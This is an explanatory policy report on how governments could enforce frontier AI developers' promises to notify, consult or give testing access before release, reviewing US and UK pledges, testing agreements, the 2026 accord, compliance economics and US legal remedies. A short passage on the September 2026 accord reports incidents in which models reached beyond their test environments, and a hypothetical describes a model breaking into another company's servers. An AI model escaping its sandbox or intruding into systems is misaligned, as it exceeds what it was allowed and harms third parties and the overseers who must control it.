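# Enforcing AI developers' commitments to notify or consult governments before deployment

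## What are notification and consultation commitments, and what would it take to enforce one?

A notification or consultation commitment is a company's promise to inform a government about an advanced AI model, or to discuss the model with officials, before releasing it. Most of these commitments concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold. Release, or deployment, means making a model available for use outside the company that built it. Using a model inside the company is called internal deployment, and a duty tied to release does not cover it unless the drafters include it.

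Press reports often call every arrangement of this kind a "review", but the word covers at least four types, which give a government very different powers.

### One release under four arrangements

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it on 1 March. The company's own tests in January showed that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them.

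Under a notification duty, the company must tell an authority something by a set time, but it need not wait for an answer or follow one. If a company tells officials on 1 February that it will release a model on 1 March, they have four weeks to alert hospitals and banks, ask the company to reconsider, or look for another law that lets them intervene.

A consultation duty requires the company to exchange views with the officials in good faith before it decides. A meeting held after managers had made an irrevocable decision about the launch would not satisfy the duty. The officials could ask for a slower rollout or stronger safeguards, but the company keeps the final decision and may still release on 1 March.

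Testing access lets government evaluators run their own tests on a working copy of the model, or through a connection to one, instead of relying on the company's account of it. The US Commerce Department gets this access through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently submitted versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could check whether the models would help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. If evaluators found that a model was more dangerous than the company believed, access alone would not give them the power to stop its deployment.

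Only a consent requirement lets the government decide whether a release goes ahead. The company may not go ahead until the authority agrees, usually by issuing a licence, so if officials have not answered by 1 March, it must keep waiting.

Legislators can strengthen a notification duty with a standstill, a fixed period after notice during which the company may not release the model. Without one, a company could satisfy a duty to give notice "before release" by sending an email an hour before launch. With a standstill of 60 days, a company that gives notice on 1 February can release the model on 2 April at the earliest. Officials can use that time to test the model, negotiate or go to court, but they need some further power to keep it off the market after that date. The effect of a standstill also depends on the default rule, which is what the law provides if the authority has not answered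 when its time runs out. If the company may then go ahead, officials must act before the deadline or lose their chance. A standstill is effectively a consent requirement if the company still cannot release the model without an answer.

The US framework of June 2026 resembles a standstill but is not one. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, provides for government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their developers plan to release them to other trusted partners. Developers provide this access voluntarily, and a separate clause states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

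### Who owes what to whom

Each arrangement can rest on a public pledge, an agreement with an agency, a statute or a treaty.

In June 2026, OpenAI said it would comply with the voluntary American order, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. The statement put the company's reputation at stake, but a public pledge does not by itself give the government a contractual right to see a particular model. Promises among competitors may add little, because an agreement among the laboratories does not bind them, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, argues.

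When a company makes an agreement with an agency, its obligation is to that agency, which usually promises something in return, such as keeping what it sees confidential. The terms determine how firmly each side is bound. According to The Next Web, the CAISI agreements are not contracts, and companies can withdraw from them at any time.

A statute binds every developer that meets its definition, whether or not the developer agrees. The developer owes the duty to the state, and the authority named in the statute enforces it. Under New York's RAISE Act, for example, large frontier developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027 and face financial penalties for violations, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A member of the public who would have benefited from a notice normally cannot sue for it unless the statute grants that right.

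Treaties bind states to each other. If two governments agree to notify one another about dangerous models, the treaty ordinarily obliges the developer's government, not the developer, to give notice. That government must use domestic law to get the information from the company. Enforcement therefore has to work both between the states and between a state and its own companies.

An executive order fits none of these forms neatly, because it directs officials rather than developers. Executive Order 14409 instructs several departments to design a framework with developers, and it disclaims any right that a party could enforce in court. A developer joins the framework by pledge or agreement.

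A commitment's legal form is a poor guide to how much control it gives the government. A statute may require only that a company send a letter, while a company may voluntarily pledge to wait for official approval and then withdraw the pledge. A binding duty can therefore give a government less influence over a release than a voluntary promise that the company keeps.

### Why governments ask and developers resist

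Governments want notice before release partly because some releases cannot be undone. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible and warns that malicious users can more easily remove the safeguards. A regulator who learns of an open-weight model on release day is too late to prevent its release. The argument for advance notice is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since the developer can cut off access, though it cannot reverse what users have already done.

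Defenders also need time to prepare. By a long-standing convention in the software industry, researchers disclose a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first. Anthropic explains that this interval lets users update before attackers exploit the flaw. In 2026 Anthropic applied a similar idea to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is adept at finding flaws. Its *Project Glasswing* gave early access to organisations responsible for critical software, including Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. Such a head start may be short. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, expected comparable hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite developers' restrictions, CyberScoop reported.

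Some defences take longer than any likely notice period. Thirty days may be enough to install a patch, but it is far too short to replace a government's encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the disclosures concerned research findings, not a coming release. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption, which has deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for important systems.

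Developers object to delay. A draft of the American order allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The signed order allows at most 30. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that developers consider adding those 30 days to their release schedules, so even a voluntary scheme can affect planning. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, observes that newer systems surpass frontier performance every year. At that rate, a 90-day wait takes up about a quarter of the time a model spends at the frontier.

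Leaks are another worry. A notice can reveal a launch date or a capability that competitors do not know about, and testing access exposes the model itself to government staff and anyone who has penetrated their networks. Executive Order 14409 therefore makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections. Evaluators and developers also come from the same pool of specialists, as The Next Web points out, so a tester may have worked for a rival.

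Developers also fear that notice will turn into permission, and some advocates propose that path. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with companies notifying the government of large training runs, then adds required risk assessments, and allows for eventual preapproval like that required for rocket launches. It argues that the assessments would add little burden because companies already assess risk before an expensive run and would only need to share the result. That is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork, but it doesn't address developers' objection to losing the final decision. The Trump administration briefly considered licensing in 2026, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. State legislation has so far gone the other way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine frameworks,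 six of them state bills, and found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

### What enforcement needs

Enforcement requires a clear duty and a trigger that brings it into force, such as a compute threshold, a test result or a planned release. A planned release is fairly easy to recognise, but capability is harder to judge. Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA uses a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", so a developer may have to ask whether its own model qualifies. Nearly two months after the order was signed, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the definition of a frontier model and the review process among the open questions. Consultation brings a further difficulty, because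 an authority can prove that no meeting took place far more easily than it can prove that a company attended with its mind made up.

The authority must also detect the breach. A public launch without notice is easy to detect, but a false or incomplete notice is much harder to catch. *Certified Safe* describes two evasions, substituting one model for another and deploying a model covertly, as a deep challenge, though it notes that regulators can detect the large-scale training that must come first. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes that legislatures receive notice of certain autonomous systems, warns that officials can easily fabricate a written summary. It recommends closed-session questioning of the people who reviewed the system, because follow-up questions make a false account harder to sustain. The argument is based on incentives rather than a trial,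 but it applies equally to a developer's safety report.

Detecting a broken commitment takes legal powers and staff. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that supervisors may need authority to request information, investigate sites and require audits. CAISI had no subpoena power when The Next Web described it. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*) that the renamed centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

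Someone must then have the right to act. CAISI could not seek an injunction, a court order that forbids or compels an act. Under a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to lawmakers in October 2026, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other department could suspend one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. This would make clear who is responsible, but nothing would happen if Commerce chose not to go to court.

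Competitors could do some of the enforcement themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which developers may promise each other to act safely, and either a competitor or an outside institution can slow down those who break the promise. In the model, a competitor who punishes another developer also slows itself down. Developers who never promised escape punishment, as they would under any purely voluntary scheme.

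A remedy has to come in time to stop a release. *Frontier AI Regulation* discusses public naming, fines and orders that keep an offender out of the market, and only the last can do this. Courts need time to issue such orders, and a standstill gives them that time. Under the Anthropic draft, independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If the developer published the weights while officials were preparing their case, winning in court would not undo the release.

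### When compliance pays

The last requirement is a sanction that outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. A developer that looks only at money will comply when

*C* < *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of complying, including sales lost by waiting, *p* is the chance that the authority detects and punishes a breach, and *F* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose that waiting 30 days costs a developer $10 million, that the penalty for not waiting is $50 million, and that the chance of having to pay it is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the developer breaks the rule. If the chance of punishment rises above 20 per cent, the expected penalty exceeds $10 million and the developer waits. Legislators could instead leave the chance at 10 per cent and raise the penalty above $100 million, or shorten the wait until it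 costs less than $5 million. A penalty below $10 million would not deter the developer even if punishment were certain.

By the same arithmetic, the four arrangements need different levels of enforcement. A letter costs almost nothing to send, so a modest penalty can secure bare notice, unless the developer expects officials to use the letter against it. In that case, *C* also includes the expected cost of their response. A standstill or a licence raises *C* directly, so it needs better detection or a heavier penalty.

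*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a version of the inequality to Indian data protection, adding reputational loss to the fine. It assumes an annual compliance cost of 100 million rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion, a reputational loss of 1 billion, and a 15 per cent chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes. Non-compliance then costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times as much as compliance, and compliance is cheaper whenever the chance exceeds roughly 3 per cent. The work concludes from this that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. The figures are illustrative, and the conclusion holds only where fines are much larger than compliance costs. Delaying a leading AI model could cost far more than a data-security programme, and the size of the penalty would then matter as much as detection.

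Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. In the model of AI safety regulation in *Both eyes open* (2023), a low detection rate requires stronger punishment, but overly strong incentives for regulators lead them to punish companies that society would prefer to leave alone. *AI Model Registries* (2024) considers fixed fines hard to calibrate for AI developers and suggests charging a percentage of annual turnover instead, so that the fine grows with the company.

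The simple inequality leaves out reputation, which can make a breach more damaging to a developer even without a fine. According to The Next Web, CAISI has leverage because companies signal responsibility by taking part and invite regulation by refusing. That pressure depends on a believable threat to legislate, which is weaker under an administration that prefers light regulation.

It also treats each release as a single event, although developers deal with the same officials year after year. *Certified Safe* draws on an observation from drug regulation that companies behave well towards a regulator whose future approvals they need. It expects the same in frontier AI because developers must soon replace each model. The effect should be strongest under a consent requirement. An authority that only receives notices cannot withhold approval for the next model, though it may have contracts or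 other favours to offer.

The inequality also doesn't account for whether people believe in the rule. Managers may give notice because they think a government ought to know, and employees who agree with them may report a breach, which raises *p*. Most of the frameworks that CSIS compared protect such whistleblowers. But a company that sees the duty as pointless may come to regard the fine as the price of an early release.

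## What have AI developers promised governments, and have they kept their word?

Between July 2023 and September 2026, leading AI developers made six main sets of promises to the American and British governments, or alongside them. All six are voluntary. Only the testing agreements of 2024 and 2026 offer a government something definite before a release, which is access to the model. As published or officially announced, none of the six sets a deadline for giving notice of a release or a penalty for a breach.

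| Date | Promise | What a government gets before a release |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | General information sharing, with no duty tied to a particular model |
| November 2023 | Bletchley testing statement | A recognised role in testing, but no company's promise to supply a model |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Some non-public information and a say on risk thresholds, both "as appropriate" |
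| August 2024 | US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Testing access |
| May 2026 | CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing access |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Nothing |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

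The second commitment comes closest to a notification duty. In it, companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They would do this by setting up or joining a forum that develops shared standards, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A company could attend such a forum without telling any official that it was about to release a particular model. The words "work toward" also make a breach hard to prove, since a company that attends the meetings is arguably doing what it promised.

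The sixth commitment is more specific. Companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases", covering their safety evaluations, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The reports are for the public, and the commitment sets no deadline, so a company could publish one after releasing the model. Companies also promised adversarial testing for major releases, with help from independent experts, but did not have to include the government among the testers.

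The commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model released since. If it means the time of each new release, they don't cover a model that is slightly weaker than a competitor's best, however dangerous that model is.

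The companies said only that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the document contains no procedure for dealing with a company that breaks one.

Four months later, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ten countries and the European Union took part in its session on testing, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In the resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The statement adds that tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Neither sentence identifies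 anyone who must hand over a model. The statement makes developers responsible for devising and conducting safety testing themselves, but they promised no notice, access or consultation. It has no provision for a breach.

A UK government press release nevertheless presented the statement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. Governments did accept a share of that responsibility, but a government could do everything expected of it under the statement, including building a testing institute, as Britain did, and still have no unreleased model to test.

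The Seoul commitments of May 2024 go further. Britain and South Korea secured them from 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Other organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies should share "more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly" with the government of the country where they have their headquarters and with other trusted actors, "as appropriate", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). None of the original 16 had its headquarters in Britain, so the British government had a claim to this information only if a company chose to treat it as a trusted actor.

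The Seoul text also provides for a weak form of consultation. Companies should seek input from trusted actors, again including home governments "as appropriate", when they define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Invited officials can therefore influence a company's general standard, but the company does not have to discuss a particular release with them.

The boldest promise is that a company will commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. On paper, this is more demanding than any notification duty. However, the company sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether the model has crossed them. A government that disagrees has no role in the process. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company could raise the level of risk it tolerates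 without breaking the commitments.

Only one of the Seoul promises had a deadline. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and anyone could check whether they had. The commitments rely on public criticism to enforce that deadline and every other promise.

### Agreements that give access

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release".

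This testing access also gives the institute some notice, because an evaluator who receives an unreleased model learns that it exists. But the announcement doesn't define a "major" model or say how long before release access must begin, so a company could meet the published wording by giving the institute access the day before launch. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in collaboration with its British counterpart. This resembles consultation, but the companies did not publicly promise to wait for the suggestions or respond to them.

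OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's agreement with NIST's AI Safety Institute more broadly than NIST did. He said it covered "pre-release testing of our future models", according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. He added that it was important for this to happen at the national level. His statement raised expectations but did not change OpenAI's obligations, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

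Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available" and also cover assessment after deployment. They support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Again, the announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no consequence for withholding a model. The Next Web reported that companies can withdraw at any time.

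The government can also change the terms. NIST disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Officials could do this without waiting for Congress, but that also means a new administration can narrow what the last one agreed to.

Five developers had testing agreements by then. Meta had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges but was not one of the five, so the government had access to only some leading developers' models.

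### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

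The accord asks each company for four layers of controls, which the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. The first is internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. This includes controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator. The fourth is a committee of independent directors that will "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", receive reports from the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

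Suppose a signatory's monitoring shows, a month before launch, that a model has broken into another company's servers. The internal team confirms the monitoring is working and arranges a fix. The auditor assesses the controls and reports to the board committee, which makes sure the fix is made. The company has then done everything the accord requires without any government official learning of the incident or the planned launch.

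These clauses impose no duty on companies to notify the government, give it access, consult it or seek its consent. Their stated aim is to give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. The government appears only in the president's signature and in a sentence acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The 2023 commitments were loose, but they mentioned sharing information with governments and required public reports on significant new models, neither of which the four layers require.

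The government does not choose the auditors either. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Companies agreed instead to meet regularly and develop standards together. An auditor whom a company selects, pays and can replace may still find real faults, but is less free than a public inspector to press an unwelcome finding.

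Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the Associated Press reported in November that his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies carry it out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step that left other questions of AI governance unanswered.

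The board committees could matter more if legislators decide to create a notification duty. If companies set them up properly, each committee will be a small group of people who receive internal and external safety reports and have a duty to act on them. Legislators could require the company to send the same reports, which otherwise stay inside the company, to a regulator.

### Disputed compliance

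The first public dispute over access was in Britain. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The responsible department said the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

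The published Bletchley statement contains no promise of this kind. The companies may have made one privately, or politicians and journalists may have read more into the statement than the companies had agreed to. Either way, the British government had no public wording it could cite against the three developers. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the companies broke a promise, and better evidence that the parties had never agreed on what was promised.

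Access improved, and by September 2025 the British institute and CAISI had jointly tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, 2025). But joint testing does not by itself show that the British institute had access to each model before its release, because a developer can give useful access late.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's safety tests and limitations. This raised the question of whether Google had kept a written promise. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one in April.

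Under the 2023 commitments, Google had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases". Its defence that the release was experimental is unconvincing, because the public could use the model and was exposed to any risks it carried. Google has a stronger case on timing, because the commitment did not require the report to be published at launch. Adding "no later than the day of release" would have set a clear deadline. However, the dispute concerned a report to the public, and Google had not promised in those commitments to notify a government.

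The most systematic early assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score the publicly disclosed behaviour of the 16 companies that had joined by 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

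Those scores depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do. A company that guards its model weights carefully but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them exposed, which probably explains part of the poor result on security. The researchers could not score companies on giving advance notice, because the 2023 commitments did not require it. Their results also predate the 2026 testing agreements and the accord.

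The newer promises are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report it promised, but only the company and the agency know whether evaluators received a model on time and with the access they needed. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the voluntary framework behind his June order on frontier models, arguing that it must be public and that the government should develop it transparently. Some secrecy is reasonable, since test results can reveal how to misuse a model, but that does not justify withholding terms such as how early a company must provide access. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept their promises.

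### The agency on the receiving end

CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million and agreements with five developers. If it spent the whole budget on testing and divided it equally, it would have $2 million a year for each developer. It would have to use that money to pay specialists whom the same developers are trying to hire.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was still acting director in November. The AP described the centre as tiny and reported staff departures, but gave no headcount. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the centre evaluates, had urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

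Two former officials also told the agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect closer contact with the president's staff to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. The change also makes companies less certain who will see their unreleased models, which may discourage the openness that voluntary testing depends on.

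Testing is becoming harder because many new products are agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human guidance. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of one that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. That takes more staff time per model, and there is no standard process for such tests yet.

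The United States has the companies and the access agreements, but only a small agency to make use of them. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money, roughly $80 million a year, but most of the leading developers are based in other countries, and neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text gives the institute a firm claim to their unreleased models.

### What voluntary testing has achieved

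Defenders of voluntary promises first argued that developers could make them faster than legislators could pass laws. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's commentary, observed that binding rules would take time to pass and that the commitments provided some accountability in the meantime. This was a good argument in July 2023, when the alternative was nothing, but it has weakened with each year that the interim arrangement has lasted. Voluntary promises still have this advantage for technical terms, which officials and developers can revise quickly as models change.

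They can also point out that developers have been candid, letting CAISI test models with weakened safeguards and models that are still unreleased. A company that expected prosecutors to receive the results might hand over only what the law required and have its lawyers supervise every exchange. No one has compared the same developer under voluntary and compulsory testing, so it is unknown how much compulsion affects candour.

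The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that testing has led companies to change their products. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic each described specific security improvements that they made voluntarily as a result of the joint American and British evaluations. These accounts come from the companies and the agency, which all have an interest in showing that the partnership works, but fixing security flaws is a real gain.

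CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, a substantial number for such a small agency. But NIST's announcement does not separate evaluations done before release from those done afterwards, so the total does not show how often the government examined a model in time to influence its launch.

This record is less reassuring because companies are free to leave. A developer has good reason to take part if it expects a good result, or a few flaws that it would like to fix anyway, but if it expects evaluators to find something serious enough to delay an important product, it has a reason to withhold the model or provide it too late for proper testing. Forty evaluations of models that companies were willing to submit are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with one that a company wanted to keep back.

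Private evaluators, whom both Amodei and Altman have promoted, have the same weakness. The Associated Press noted that companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside firms. One possible role for a public agency is to check the private evaluators' work and warn other departments about what it finds. To do that reliably, CAISI would need the right to see a model even when its developer preferred not to show it, and none of the agreements announced so far provides that right.

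## Can a voluntary promise be enforced in court?

Courts can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise, but usually only after the release that the promise was meant to delay. American law has no general rule requiring companies to keep their public promises. A court needs something more, such as proof that the company traded the promise for something, misled customers or investors with it, lied to officials, or charged the government for keeping it.

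Suppose a developer announces on its website that it will give the US government 30 days with each new model before release. On 1 September it gives evaluators at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to a new model. On 10 September it releases the model to the public. Without the words "before release" in its promise, the company could argue that officials still got their 30 days, 20 of them after the launch.

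| Route | Who may bring the case | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The government, as the other party | Damages or, rarely, an order to wait |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An end to the deception, with fines if the company breaks a later order |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | Injunctions, fines or refunds, depending on the state |
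| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors who traded | Damages or fines |
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Federal prosecutors | Fines or prison |
| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf | Three times the government's loss, plus fines |

### Contract

In a contract, each side must give or promise something in return for what the other offers. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to apply, and both sides must intend to be bound. The announcement on the website does not meet the first requirement, because the government gave nothing in return.

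A testing agreement comes closer to being enforceable, since the agency typically offers confidentiality and expert testing in return for access. Courts decide whether a "memorandum of understanding" is binding by looking at what it says and how the parties behave, not at its title. A clause saying that it is not binding usually settles the question. Because companies can leave the CAISI agreements at any time, the developer could withdraw by email on day 9 and release the model on day 10 without breaking any legal duty. If a binding agreement required 60 days' notice of withdrawal, the developer's duties would still apply on day 10.

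If there is no contract, the government can fall back on promissory estoppel, which allows a court to enforce a promise made without an exchange. The court may do so if the company should have expected someone to rely on the promise, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent $400,000 on specialists for a 30-day test, and the developer deployed its model without waiting. The center would have a plausible claim, but the court might award only the wasted money. In that case, a developer that expected to lose $10 million in sales by waiting would still save money by breaking its promise.

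Damages are hard to calculate because nobody knows what 20 lost days of testing are worth. That helps the government argue for specific performance, a court order requiring the company to do what it promised, which courts reserve for cases where money is inadequate. The order would have to come before the release to preserve the government's chance to test the model first.

If officials learned of the plan on day 8, they could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take effect within hours. They would have to show that they were likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured an order. A plan to publish a dangerous model's weights would be strong evidence of irreparable harm. The government would find it harder to show that it was likely to win if the agreement let the company leave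 at will.

Other victims would usually have no contract claim. Courts presume that members of the public cannot sue on a government contract that benefits them unless it clearly gives them that right. A hospital attacked on day 12, for example, could not demand the missing 20 days of testing.

### Deception of customers

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect a consumer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

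Four days after the White House pledges of July 2023, a law-firm article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for transferring European data to the United States. It also judges the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting doesn't always protect a company. The article acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlement, so judges have seldom ruled on the theory.

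The developer's promise is more specific than most of those pledges, but the FTC would struggle to show that it mattered to customers. Many people who use a chatbot have never heard of CAISI. The case would be much stronger if the company's salespeople had told banks that every model underwent 30 days of government testing. A bank that bought access on day 11 would then not have received what the company described.

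The company could also say that it meant to keep the promise at first but later changed its mind. The FTC's best reply would be that the promise stayed on the website after managers decided to release early, misleading everyone who read it from then on. A company with a careful lawyer would post a change of policy on day 9, which would weaken the FTC's case without helping the government's testers.

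State attorneys general have similar powers under consumer laws and are already applying those laws to AI, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Some states can also fine a first offender, which the FTC generally cannot do under section 5. California's attorney general, for example, can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 10,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $25 million. Private plaintiffs in California must show that they lost money or property because of the deception, so a subscriber would have to prove that the promise influenced her purchase.

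These laws can cover statements about more than a product's features. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate when it publicly defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had addressed them to potential customers to protect its sales. The parties settled in 2003, before any court decided whether the statements were false. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a developer's advertisements about its cooperation with the government are commercial speech.

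A competitor that kept its own promise might sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. It would have to show that customers chose the developer because they believed the 30-day claim. It could not recover sales lost simply because the developer's product came out first.

### How Facebook's promises became orders

The FTC's case against Facebook shows how the agency can turn a company's promises into enforceable duties. In November 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with telling users they could keep information private while repeatedly sharing it or making it public. For example, users could limit a post to their friends, but apps those friends used could still collect the data. Facebook settled. The final order, issued in August 2012, imposed no fine but barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required the company to get users' express consent before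 overriding their settings and to undergo independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years.

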